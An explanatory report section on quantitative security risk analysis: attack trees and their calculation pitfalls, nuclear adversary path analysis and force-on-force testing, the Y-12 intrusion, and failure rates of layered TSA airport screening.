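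| Best chance of going unnoticed, if the steps are independent | Multiply | Take the highest |
| Greatest damage | Add | Take the highest |

Time needs two rows because a lone burglar has to switch off the alarm and quiet the dog one after the other, while two burglars can do both at once. Some attack trees have a separate "sequential AND" gate for steps that must happen in order. Nuclear security analysts also compare the time an intruder needs on each physical route with the time guards need to respond.

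The analyst can also combine attributes, for example to find the cheapest attack that requires no special equipment. However, Mauw and Oostdijk found that the method does not work for one plausible attribute, the cost of defending against every attack. It seems natural to take the lowest value at an AND gate, where the defender has to block only one step of each attack, and to add the values at an OR gate, where the defender has to block every alternative.

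In Mauw and Oostdijk's example, a thief must open a door after stealing the key, forcing the lock or picking it. Suppose securing the door costs $5,000 and preventing each of the other three steps costs $3,000. If the analyst draws the door once, blocking all three alternatives costs $9,000, and the AND gate takes the cheaper option, $5,000. If the analyst draws three separate attacks, each including the door, each costs $3,000 to block, and the total is $9,000. The trees describe the same attacks but give different answers, so the cost of defense fails Mauw and Oostdijk's test. To pass, the operation at the AND gate has to distribute over the operation at the OR gate, as multiplication distributes over addition.

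### Steps that several branches share

Even cost and probability can go wrong when one event appears in several branches. Suppose an engineer draws the facility layer by layer instead of route by route. The thief has to get past the lock and the alarm, and the guard could open the door or switch off the alarm:

- Thief enters the storeroom (AND)
  - Thief gets past the lock (OR): defeats it, or bribes the guard
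  - Thief gets past the alarm (OR): defeats it, or bribes the guard

The minimal cut sets are still {lock, alarm} and {guard}. But an engineer who works up the tree gate by gate treats the guard as two separate guards:

| | Gate by gate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability with two layers | 0.00023 | 0.0012 |
| Failure probability with the inner door added | 0.0000025 | 0.0010 |
| Cheapest attack with two layers | $25,000 | $15,000 |
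| Cheapest attack with the inner door added | $40,000 | $15,000 |

With three layers, the gate-by-gate probability is almost 400 times too low. It also makes the inner door seem well worth buying, even though the guard can open that door too. This is another form of the common-cause error from the fuel depot.

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately count a repeated step each time it occurs. That is correct if the guard demands a new bribe for each layer, but not if one bribe buys his help with every layer. This problem does not arise when measuring the skill an attack requires, because using the same skill twice takes no more skill than using it once.

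One remedy is to find the minimal cut sets first and calculate with those, although their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Another is a binary decision diagram, which considers each event only once along any path. For the facility, it might start with the guard. If he takes the bribe, the thief is in. Otherwise the lock has to fail, and then the alarm:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0012

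Both remedies work only if the analyst recognizes that the events are the same. If one engineer writes "door opened from inside" and another writes "alarm switched off", and neither notices that the guard could do both, no calculation will correct the tree.

### Attack-defense trees

An attack-defense tree is an attack tree that also includes the defender's measures. The analyst attaches a defense to the step it blocks, and can then attach the attacker's response to that defense. Under "bribes the guard", for example, the owner might add a rule that a second guard must approve every entry, and the thief could respond by bribing the second guard too.

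Suppose that the second guard has the same price and the same failure probability, and that the guards do not collude:

| Defense | Failure probability of the facility | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | $15,000 |
| Inner door | 0.0010 | $15,000 |
| Second guard | 0.0002 | $30,000 |
| Both | 0.000003 | $30,000 |

The second guard is better than the inner door by both measures. If the owner already has the second guard, adding the door cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 67 but still does not raise the cost of the cheapest attack, because a thief can bribe both guards for $30,000.

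Schneier gives a similar example of a safe. The cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, presumably because the attacker would hire thugs to threaten the person instead. Blocking the cheapest route therefore raises the attacker's minimum cost by at most the difference in cost between that route and the next cheapest one.

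### Attack-fault trees

Some incidents need both an attack and an accident. A burglar might wait for a power cut that disables the alarm, or hackers might trigger a fire alarm that automatically unlocks the doors. Analysts model such combinations with an attack-fault tree, in which some bottom events are accidental failures and others are attack steps. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) introduced the method and software techniques for estimating the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption.

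One number can't summarize such a tree, because an attacker who spends more may have a higher chance of success. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) instead calculates the Pareto front, the set of attacks for which no alternative is cheaper without being less likely to succeed, or more likely to succeed without costing more.

His introductory example has two components, either of which can shut down a system. A component stops working only if it has an accidental failure, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who has to act before seeing any failures has three sensible choices:

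- Spend nothing and never succeed.
- Spend 10 on one component and succeed half the time.
- Spend 20 on both and succeed 75 percent of the time.

An attacker who can see failures before acting waits until a component has failed, then attacks only that one. This strategy also succeeds 75 percent of the time, but it costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average. The components are the same, so the saving comes entirely from information, as it did for the terrorist who could investigate a plan before choosing it.

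Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg then analyzed an oil pipeline, using a tree adapted from the 2017 paper. The pipeline leaks if a cyberattack on its control system coincides with a pipe failure, or if the pipe fails and the protection mechanism then fails too. He set the accident probabilities for a period of one year and measured the attacker's cost as expected attack time. Of about two billion possible strategies, only four were on the Pareto front:

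| Attacker's maximum cost | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.0040 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The top row gives the risk from accidents alone. An attack effort of 346 nearly doubles it. Increasing the effort by about 1 percent, from 541 to 546, raises the probability from 5 percent to certainty, so an attacker who can manage 541 will almost always manage 546. A safety study that considered only accidents would report a probability of 0.0021 and miss this jump.

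The last row shows certainty partly because attack steps in the model always succeed once the attacker has paid for them. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg notes that an analyst can represent an unreliable step by joining it to a chance event with an AND gate. He also replaced the varying attack times in the earlier model with averages. The table is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of the danger to any real pipeline.

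The calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg used a binary decision diagram, which needed only 66 nodes for the pipeline. The diagram combines the chance nodes and decision nodes from the terrorism models, and the program works through it from end to beginning. At a chance node, which represents an accidental failure, the program averages the success probabilities of the two outcomes. At a decision node, which represents an attack step, it keeps the results of both attacking and not attacking, then discards any that costs more without improving the chance of success.

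In 2021 Budde and colleagues pointed out that none of the methods they had examined for combining fault trees and attack trees included defenses against attacks. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies a method that combines all three. Drawing large trees by hand is slow, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes tools that generate attack-fault trees. Domain experts tried the tools in a user study.

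*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 ways of analyzing safety and security together, none of which had special components for representing how the two interact. Its running example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. An analyst who counts the lock only as a layer against burglars will miss the fire risk it adds.

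### Objections and replies

An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Shostack (2014), in a book chapter also titled *Attack Trees*, gives the example of pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe and then hitting it with a hammer. Drawing a tree may not lead the analyst to this idea, and nobody can know how many branches a tree should have. If a thief could copy the cleaner's key to the storeroom for $5,000, the cheapest attack would cost $5,000, however carefully the analyst had priced the lock, the alarm and the guard.

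To find missing attacks, Schneier suggests having someone else add to the tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Shostack suggests asking of each event whether it could happen another way, then comparing the tree with published lists of attacks. He recommends a fraud tree from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, partly because it draws on experience of exposing real frauds, though it presumably leaves out frauds that nobody has detected. These checks make omissions less likely but don't rule them out, as Schneier admits. Adding a missing alternative can only lower the estimated cost of the cheapest attack, so the facility's owner should read $15,000 as "at most $15,000".

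Critics also object that analysts invent the values at the bottom of the tree. Analysts can often use maintenance records for component failures but may have nothing comparable for attacks, and Budde and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are very hard to know. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, calls probability calculations debatable for the security fault trees that Brooke and Paige proposed in 2003. The dispute over terrorism risk was also about whether analysts should put probabilities on deliberate attacks at all.

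Steiner and Liggesmeyer propose keeping probabilities for accidental failures and rating attack steps on a simpler scale, such as low, medium and high. This avoids false precision, but the scale doesn't show whether three medium steps are harder than one high one, which is what someone adding layers wants to know. For some systems, defenders can measure the attacker's effort instead of guessing it.

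Another reply is that a decision may not require accurate values. The inner door leaves the cheapest attack unchanged as long as the guard's price is $30,000 or less, so the owner does not need to know whether the guard would accept $5,000 or $25,000. An analyst can check this by varying each value and seeing when the advice changes. If it changes within the range of reasonable guesses, the analyst at least knows which value is worth investigating.

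A third objection is that real attackers do not always choose the cheapest route. They may fear prison, enjoy a technical challenge or know nothing about the guard. Schneier anticipated this and wrote that analysts must combine a tree with knowledge about attackers. Organized criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of jail, some terrorists are willing to die, and bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe anyone. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, part of a book on secure servers, adds that cost estimates often assume an attacker who hires other people. Time may be a better measure for a skilled attacker who works alone.

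The storeroom's owner could repeat the calculation for several kinds of thief:

| Thief | Cheapest attack without the inner door | With the inner door |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to bribe and pays full price for everything | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Afraid that the guard would report a bribe | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Skilled burglar who defeats any device for a quarter of the usual cost | $7,500 | $13,750 |
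| The guard himself | $0 | $0 |

The inner door is useless against a guard who steals or a thief who bribes the guard, but it nearly doubles the cost for the other two attackers. An owner who mainly fears skilled burglars should therefore buy the door, even though it looked like a waste of money in the original tree.

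## Adversary path analysis in nuclear security

The operator of a nuclear plant has less to guess about the attacker than the storeroom's owner did, because the government issues a description of the attacker the plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. Analysts then search for the route that gives this attacker the best chance of success. They could draw the routes as an attack tree, but their method also compares the time the attacker needs with the time the guards need to arrive.

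### The design basis threat

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the design basis threat for commercial nuclear plants, and the Department of Energy writes one for nuclear weapons sites. The NRC's version has been in federal regulations since 1979, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC imposed new requirements by order in April 2003 and later wrote similar ones into a general rule, *Design Basis Threat*.

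The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, covers sabotage that releases radiation and theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. For both, operators generally have to prepare for:

- attackers with military training who know which equipment to attack and are "willing to kill or be killed"
- one group or several, entering at one point or at several
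- automatic weapons with silencers, and explosives that a person can carry
- an insider who supplies information, opens doors, disables alarms or joins the fighting
- a truck bomb or a boat bomb, possibly timed to coincide with an assault
- an internal threat
- a cyberattack

The number of attackers and the size of the bombs are secret.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose guidance is advisory, recommends that each government write a design basis threat from its own assessment of who might attack. At a minimum, it recommends one for sites that hold enough material for a weapon or where sabotage could cause serious radiological harm. Two countries can therefore set different standards for similar plants.

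The American list includes trucks and boats but no aircraft. The NRC relies on other federal agencies to prevent an attack with a hijacked airliner, and requires operators to plan how they would cool the fuel after a large explosion or fire. Another regulation excuses operators from defending against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, which is the government's job.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and concentrate on credible risks. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would keep the design basis threat as the standard for reactors but remove many specific requirements. Operators would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They could rely partly on the police, or entirely if the commissioners approved. A plant would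 be exempt from most of the physical security rules if its operator could show, without counting on guards or staff, that the attacker could not cause a large release of radiation.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to save owners money and that plants would become easier to attack. The comment period closed on July 27, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early October.

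Whichever side is right about the motive, removing fixed minimums makes security depend more on each operator's analysis. If an operator wrongly concludes that six guards are enough, no rule will require the other four.

### Detection, delay and response

Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed path analysis in the 1970s. The method starts from the fact that guards have to arrive before the intruder finishes. They set out only after someone notices the intruder, so a barrier the intruder passes before the first alarm gives them no extra time.

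The analyst first draws an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as nested areas with the target in the middle. At each boundary the analyst lists every way across, such as a fence, a gate, a door or a wall. A path is one choice at each boundary, so a site with four boundaries and three ways across each has 81 paths.

Suppose that a saboteur wants to blow up equipment in a locked room, and that guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm. On one path, the saboteur has these tasks:

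| Task | Time needed | Chance that a sensor detects the saboteur at the start of the task | Time left when that sensor goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 minute | 0.5 | 8 minutes |
| Cross the yard | 1 minute | No sensor | |
| Force the building door | 2 minutes | 0.7 | 6 minutes |
| Break into the equipment room | 3 minutes | 0.9 | 4 minutes |
| Set off the explosives | 1 minute | No sensor | |

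An alarm at the fence or the building door leaves the guards enough time. An alarm at the equipment room does not, although that sensor is the best of the three. The building door is the critical detection point, the last place on the path where an alarm still comes early enough. The chance of interrupting the saboteur therefore depends on the first two sensors:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.85

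The guards also have to win the fight. If they do so 90 percent of the time, the system's effectiveness on this path is

0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765

Multiplying the miss rates of all three sensors gives a 1.5 percent chance that they all miss an attack, so the chance of detection is 98.5 percent. But that figure includes late detections, and in more than a tenth of attacks the first alarm would come too late for the response force to stop the adversary.

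The timeline also shows where to spend money. Two more minutes of delay in the yard would not change the result, because the saboteur would still need only four minutes after reaching the equipment room. Two more minutes of delay at the equipment room's door would leave enough time to respond to an alarm from the third sensor, raising effectiveness to 0.89. Cutting the response time from five minutes to three and a half would do the same.

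An intruder who knows the site will move quietly until the critical detection point and quickly after it, because noise no longer matters by then. Analysts therefore use the lowest plausible detection rates before that point and the shortest plausible delays after it. A barrier that takes ten minutes to cut silently might take one minute to breach with explosives.

### The EASI calculation

The critical detection point treats every duration as exact. Sandia's Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI) lets durations vary, so that each sensor counts in proportion to the chance that guards arrive in time. For each sensor, the analyst multiplies four probabilities:

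1. All earlier sensors miss the intruder.
2. This sensor detects the intruder.
3. The alarm reaches the guards.
4. The guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

The probability of interruption is the sum of these products. EASI calculates the fourth probability by treating the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time as independent and normally distributed.

Suppose that each duration in the example has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, a common assumption, and that alarms always reach the guards:

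| Sensor | Chance that it gives the first alarm | Chance that guards then arrive in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.470 |
| Building door | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.246 |
| Equipment room | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.29 | 0.039 |

The total is about 0.755 instead of 0.85, and effectiveness falls from 0.765 to 0.68. Most of the difference comes from the building door, where the guards have only a minute to spare on average and arrive too late in three cases out of ten.

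### The weakest path

Suppose the saboteur could also come through the loading dock, where two sensors have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 of detecting an intruder in time. By the simpler calculation, the chance of interruption there is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and effectiveness is 0.63. A saboteur who knows both routes will choose the dock, so effectiveness for the whole site is 0.63, however well defended the other path is.

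If the operator replaced the fence sensor with one that detects 90 percent of intruders, the first path would improve to 0.87 and the site would stay at 0.63. If the operator instead added a third sensor at the dock that detects 60 percent of intruders in time, the dock path would rise to 0.79. The fence would then be the easier route, and the site's figure would be 0.765.

For a large site, a computer searches the diagram for the path with the lowest value. This improves on multiplying layers because the analyst does not have to estimate how likely an attack is or which route attackers usually take. Both questions caused much trouble in the dispute over terrorism risk.

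Within each path, however, the formula still multiplies the sensors' miss rates as if they were independent. Suppose one night in four is stormy. In a storm, the fence sensor misses every intruder and the door sensor misses 90 percent. On other nights, they miss 33 and 10 percent. Their average miss rates are still 50 and 30 percent, but 25 percent of intruders who come on random nights now go undetected by both sensors, instead of the 15 percent the formula gives, so the chance of interruption is 0.75.

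A saboteur who waits for a storm gets past both sensors 90 percent of the time, which reduces effectiveness to 0.09. An analyst who thinks of storms can calculate the path's effectiveness separately for stormy nights.

Multiplying by the guards' chance of winning also assumes independence, but attackers skilled enough to evade a sensor are probably better than average in a fight.

### Force-on-force exercises

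Regulators can check some of these numbers with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach vital equipment while the plant's guards defend it. Both sides use laser equipment that registers hits, and controllers decide what the simulated explosives would have done.

Federal law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years, and to simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable. In 2023 the agency conducted 184 security inspections at reactors and fuel plants, 18 of them force-on-force, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024).

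The realism of the exercises has been in dispute for decades. In *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that plants had used extra guards or barriers during the exercises, and that the mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and used unrealistic weapons. The NRC relaunched the program in November 2004.

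The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now changing its security inspection program again. Until this year, inspectors rated a plant's performance as effective, ineffective or indeterminate. An ineffective rating led to a formal finding of "very low safety significance", and the operator had to correct the problem. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff proposed dropping these labels because they had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude, and because time-outs and simulated effects can distort the result.

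Staff also proposed letting operators write the attack scenarios. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would still select the targets, attack routes and attackers' abilities, and would have to approve each scenario. The commissioners accepted both proposals in April 2026 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

The commissioners rejected a request for two NRC-run exercises per inspection. Staff had argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. Under the decision, the NRC runs one exercise and inspects another that the operator runs. After the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the NRC will only observe a single operator-run exercise.

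The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the wider changes to security inspections as a way to keep the same goals with about half the resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the end of agency-led testing. The staff paper listed possible doubts about independence as one disadvantage of letting operators design their own tests.

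Two less prominent changes may matter more against adaptive attackers. Staff plan to cap how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. They also plan to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through "unattended openings", which are narrow passages that cross the security boundary. They say these tactics produced unfair and unrealistic fights, and that other inspections will examine such routes. But a real attacker would have good reason to prefer a route that the guards have never practiced defending.

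Exercises are also too rare to measure effectiveness. A site with a true effectiveness of 0.765 would win about three exercises in four, so one win hardly distinguishes it from a much better site. Ten wins in a row would show only that effectiveness is probably above 0.74, and at one exercise every three years, ten exercises would take about 30 years.

Combining results from many plants would give a better estimate of how often defenses fail. But without official ratings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* can no longer include a count of failed exercises.

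### The Y-12 intrusion

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons, defaced its walls, and hit one of them with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how one layer after another failed:

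- Alarms: they went off, but supervisors did not promptly send an officer to look. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.
- Fixed camera: the one covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months.
- Movable camera: it showed the intruders as they cut through the fences, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Policy did not allow officers to assess alarms with a moving camera, partly because an intruder can watch where it points.
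- Barriers: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, had dropped a planned delay barrier during construction.
- Guards near the building: they heard the hammering and assumed that it came from maintenance workers.
- First responder: he did not notice the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender. He then let them roam around and take things out of their backpacks.

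In terms of path analysis, the sensors worked. An assessment two months earlier had indicated a high probability of detecting intruders, and the inspector general did not dispute it, but it had covered only the alarm system. An alarm gives guards more time only if someone identifies its cause and responds, and those steps had failed.

Several failures had the same causes. When equipment broke, managers relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to check where an alarm had gone off. This made the camera and the patrol depend on the same guards. A senior NNSA official said that overuse of these measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Under pressure to cut spending, the guard contractor had also ended nightly interior patrols and reduced roving ones.

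Repairs were slow because the maintenance staff were also installing an $85 million security upgrade, with no extra workers. Equipment tests checked only for a signal, so nobody knew how long another security feature had been broken. That feature would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Guards often learned that a camera was out only when they tried to use it.

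One company maintained the equipment and another supplied the guards, so no contractor was responsible for how the two worked together. Managers received a list of broken equipment every day but never analyzed the combined effect of the failures. Federal officials on the site believed they could not order repairs as long as a compensatory measure was in place. Their own reports, based on the contractors' self-assessments, rated the site highly.

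A path calculation using the equipment's official detection rates would not have shown any of this. The analyst would have needed to know the actual rates on that night, with those guards, and that the same neglect had lowered several of those rates at once.

The incident is strong evidence that the outer layers were weak, because three activists defeated them without firearms or inside help. It does not prove that armed thieves could have taken uranium, since the activists never entered the building.

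Tests at Y-12 had their own common cause of failure, because guards could see test material in advance. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test, and that there were accounts of similar conduct since the mid-1980s. After the 2012 break-in, the inspector general's office reported that an inspector had found a copy of a test for guards in a patrol vehicle the day before they were due to take it. Testing stopped while officials rewrote the test.

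### Insiders and stronger attackers

Path analysis suits an outsider who has to cross one boundary after another. An employee has permission to cross most of them and can spread the work over months, so no sensor goes off and no timeline starts. In the example, an alarm operator who ignored the first two sensors would reduce the chance of interruption from 0.85 to zero. The formula also omits Sagan's warning that a larger guard force is more likely to include an insider. In the formula, extra guards would only raise the chance of winning.

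The design basis threat requires operators to consider insiders, and analysts can recalculate a path with a particular sensor or guard removed. But they still have to decide which employees might help an attacker and what each could disable. This is the same problem as recognizing shared steps in an attack tree.

Operators address insiders mostly through other measures, such as background checks and supervision. The proposed NRC rule would relax some of these, for example by ending repeat credit checks and reducing random drug tests for most employees. The NRC says repeat credit checks add little to criminal-record updates and observation of behavior.

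The other weakness is that the government decides in advance how strong an attacker operators must plan for. Attackers can exceed that limit, and operators have little reason to pay for protection beyond it. Some limit is necessary because no private guard force could defeat an army, and the NRC can revise the limit as conditions change.

Suppose guards beat a group of the official size 90 percent of the time but a group with three more people only 40 percent of the time. On the example path, effectiveness would fall from 0.765 to 0.34. The site could meet every requirement without anyone calculating the 0.34. Repeating the analysis for somewhat larger groups would show whether effectiveness declines gradually or drops sharply just above the official size.

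## Airport security layers and their red-team failure rates

Mock attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to measure how often the defenses fail. Undercover tests at American airports provide more data. One round that reporters revealed in 2015 had 70 attempts, about the number of mock attacks the NRC runs in four years. But those tests covered only the passenger checkpoint, one of many layers that protect an airliner.

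### The layers

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the September 11 attacks. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, reproduce the agency's list of 21 layers:

| Where they work | Layers |
|---|---|
| Before the airport | Intelligence, international partnerships, customs and border protection, a terrorism task force of FBI agents and police, the no-fly list and passenger prescreening, crew vetting |
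| At the airport | Patrols by mixed "VIPR" teams, explosives dogs, behavior detection officers, document checkers, checkpoint screeners, checked-baggage screening, inspectors, random employee screening, bomb appraisal officers |
| On the aircraft | Air marshals, armed pilots, trained crew, police officers who happen to be on board, hardened cockpit doors, passengers |

The agency claimed in TSA's *Layers of Security*, a page on its website, that each layer alone could stop a terrorist attack. An article in International Airport Review, written from the agency's point of view, added that in combination "their security value is multiplied". The claim about single layers is true even of a layer that stops one attack in a hundred. Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently, and several share staff or information:

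- VIPR teams include air marshals, inspectors and behavior detection officers, who also make up three other layers.
- Document checkers and checkpoint screeners belong to the same workforce of about 30,000. According to a leaflet from TSA (2019), officers trained in behavior detection also check passengers' identity.
- The no-fly list draws partly on FBI watch lists, according to INFORMS's *Safer Skies* (2008). A recruit whom the FBI has never heard of may therefore get past its investigators, the no-fly list and the document checker, who will see a genuine passport.

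On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab carried a bomb under his clothes onto a Northwest Airlines flight. PBS noted that he appeared to have bypassed every security layer except his fellow passengers.

### Covert tests of the checkpoint

In May 1994 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw airport security, tested conventional X-ray screening of baggage. The FAA found a "low probability" of detecting a moderately sophisticated bomb, according to a congressional audit. Flight Safety Foundation (1996), which quotes the audit, gives neither a miss rate nor the number of tests.

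*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) describes undercover tests from 2003 in which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that screeners at 15 airports repeatedly missed weapons and explosives. The public did not learn the failure rate. Other government reports suggested that screeners found about 80 percent of certain prohibited items. Those items did not include plastic explosives, so the two findings are compatible.

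The best-known result was leaked. In 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that the inspector general's testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Other officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Officials would not tell reporters exactly when the tests took place (Fortune, 2015).

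Testers got through in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of 95.7 percent. The exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval is 88.0 to 99.1 percent. This interval assumes the 70 tests were independent, and it should be wider if the testers repeated a few tricks at the same airports.

ABC and CNN both referred to tests at dozens of airports. According to 50SKYSHADES, the inspector general, John Roth, told a Senate subcommittee about tests at eight airports, which may or may not have been the same tests.

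The 2017 results are less certain because the official report is classified and both published figures come from ABC's unnamed source. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* gives a figure of about 80 percent. A fall from 96 to 80 percent might be an improvement, but nobody has published the number of tests. If there were only 20, the interval for the 2017 rate would run from 56 to 94 percent, which overlaps the one for 2015.

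The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed six TSA programs in *Aviation Security* (2017). TSA had data on how well checkpoint screening, checked baggage screening, dogs and prescreening detected threats, but none for air marshals or behavior detection. GAO left the covert test results out of the public version because TSA considered them classified or sensitive.

### What a 96 percent miss rate measures

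The testers posed as passengers and tried to defeat the screening. In 2013, TSA administrator John Pistole called such testers "super terrorists," according to The New American, a partisan magazine. The screeners' miss rate therefore describes cases that experts chose, and screeners would probably do much better against travelers who had forgotten they were carrying a pocketknife.

Against an adaptive adversary, test cases chosen by experts are more useful to a defender than a random mix. The resulting failure rate may still overstate how often attackers who know less than the testers would succeed, though outsiders can learn a lot. Researchers bought a Secure 1000, a body scanner that airports had used until 2013, as surplus on eBay and studied it in a laboratory. According to UC San Diego, they concluded that secret government testing had not produced a machine that could resist attackers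 who study and adapt. The failure rate may also understate how often the most capable attackers would succeed, because it averages over all the tricks the testers tried.

The tests also began at the checkpoint. The testers did not have to recruit anyone, buy explosives without attracting attention, build a working bomb or overcome the passengers. The leaked rate therefore gives only an upper limit for the whole system. If all attackers were as good as the testers, at most 96 percent would get past every layer, a limit too high to be of much use.

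The checkpoint itself consists of several measures. In one of the 2015 tests, the metal detector went off, but during the pat-down that followed, screeners missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. As at Y-12, the alarm worked but didn't help because the response to it was poor.

### Stewart and Mueller's reliability model

Mark Stewart of the University of Newcastle in Australia and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, estimated the whole system's miss rate against a terrorist organization determined to bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. They removed five of TSA's layers that were irrelevant or that they discussed separately, such as cockpit doors, and added two others, the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion.

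Each layer has a disruption rate, which is one minus its miss rate:

| Disruption rate | Layers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Aircraft survives |
| 35% | Bomb is defective |
| 30% | Checkpoint screening |
| 25% | FBI and police; passengers |
| 15% | Intelligence |
| 5% | International partnerships, customs, no-fly list and prescreening, VIPR teams, dogs, document checkers, bomb appraisal officers, cabin crew |
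| 1% | Behavior detection officers, inspectors, police officers on board, air marshals |

The air marshals' figure assumes that they are on 20 percent of flights and would stop 5 percent of bombers there. Stewart and Mueller treat the layers as independent and multiply the miss rates. An attacker gets past all the layers before boarding with probability 0.31 and past those on board with probability 0.70, so the chance of destroying the aircraft is

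0.31 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.07

They therefore conclude that the layers disrupt about 93 percent of such attacks. They put the figure at about 98 percent for a lone attacker, who is less likely to attract police attention but more likely to build a faulty bomb.

Most of Stewart and Mueller's inputs are judgments. Because there was little data, they chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them into numbers, 25 percent for that one. For the checkpoint, a former chief risk officer at TSA had estimated a disruption rate of 75 to 85 percent, while the leaked tests imply about 4 percent.

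In the model, this disagreement has little effect on the share of attacks disrupted, which falls from 93.1 to 90.6 percent when the checkpoint's detection rate drops from 30 to 5 percent. This is one reason not to read the 2015 leak as a 96 percent chance of destroying an airliner. But the attacker's chance of success rises by more than a third, from 6.9 to 9.4 percent.

The two most effective layers in the table, the chance that the bomb fails and the chance that the aircraft survives, are not security measures. Without them, an attack would succeed 21 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. Both chances depend on the attacker's skill.

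### Do the layers affect each other?

Stewart and Mueller defend treating the layers as independent by arguing that most do not influence each other. They point out that dogs "do not care whether there is an air marshal aboard", but concede that passengers who know about a marshal might be less willing to tackle a bomber.

That defense is incomplete because layers can fail together without influencing each other, as the two intrusion detectors did in heavy traffic. A well-prepared attacker is likely to be harder than average for the police, the document checker and the screeners all to detect.

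Some layers probably do influence each other. A chapter of *Efficient aviation security* (2012), by the research institute RAND, covers how security measures work together. According to RAND's summary, *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), layers can reinforce each other or get in each other's way. For example, screening may agitate ordinary passengers so much that behavior detection officers cannot pick out a nervous terrorist. Reason's article *RAND Does What the TSA Won't* quotes two more possibilities from the report. Screeners may become less vigilant because they trust a body scanner, and a device that produces many false alarms may take up staff time that other layers need.

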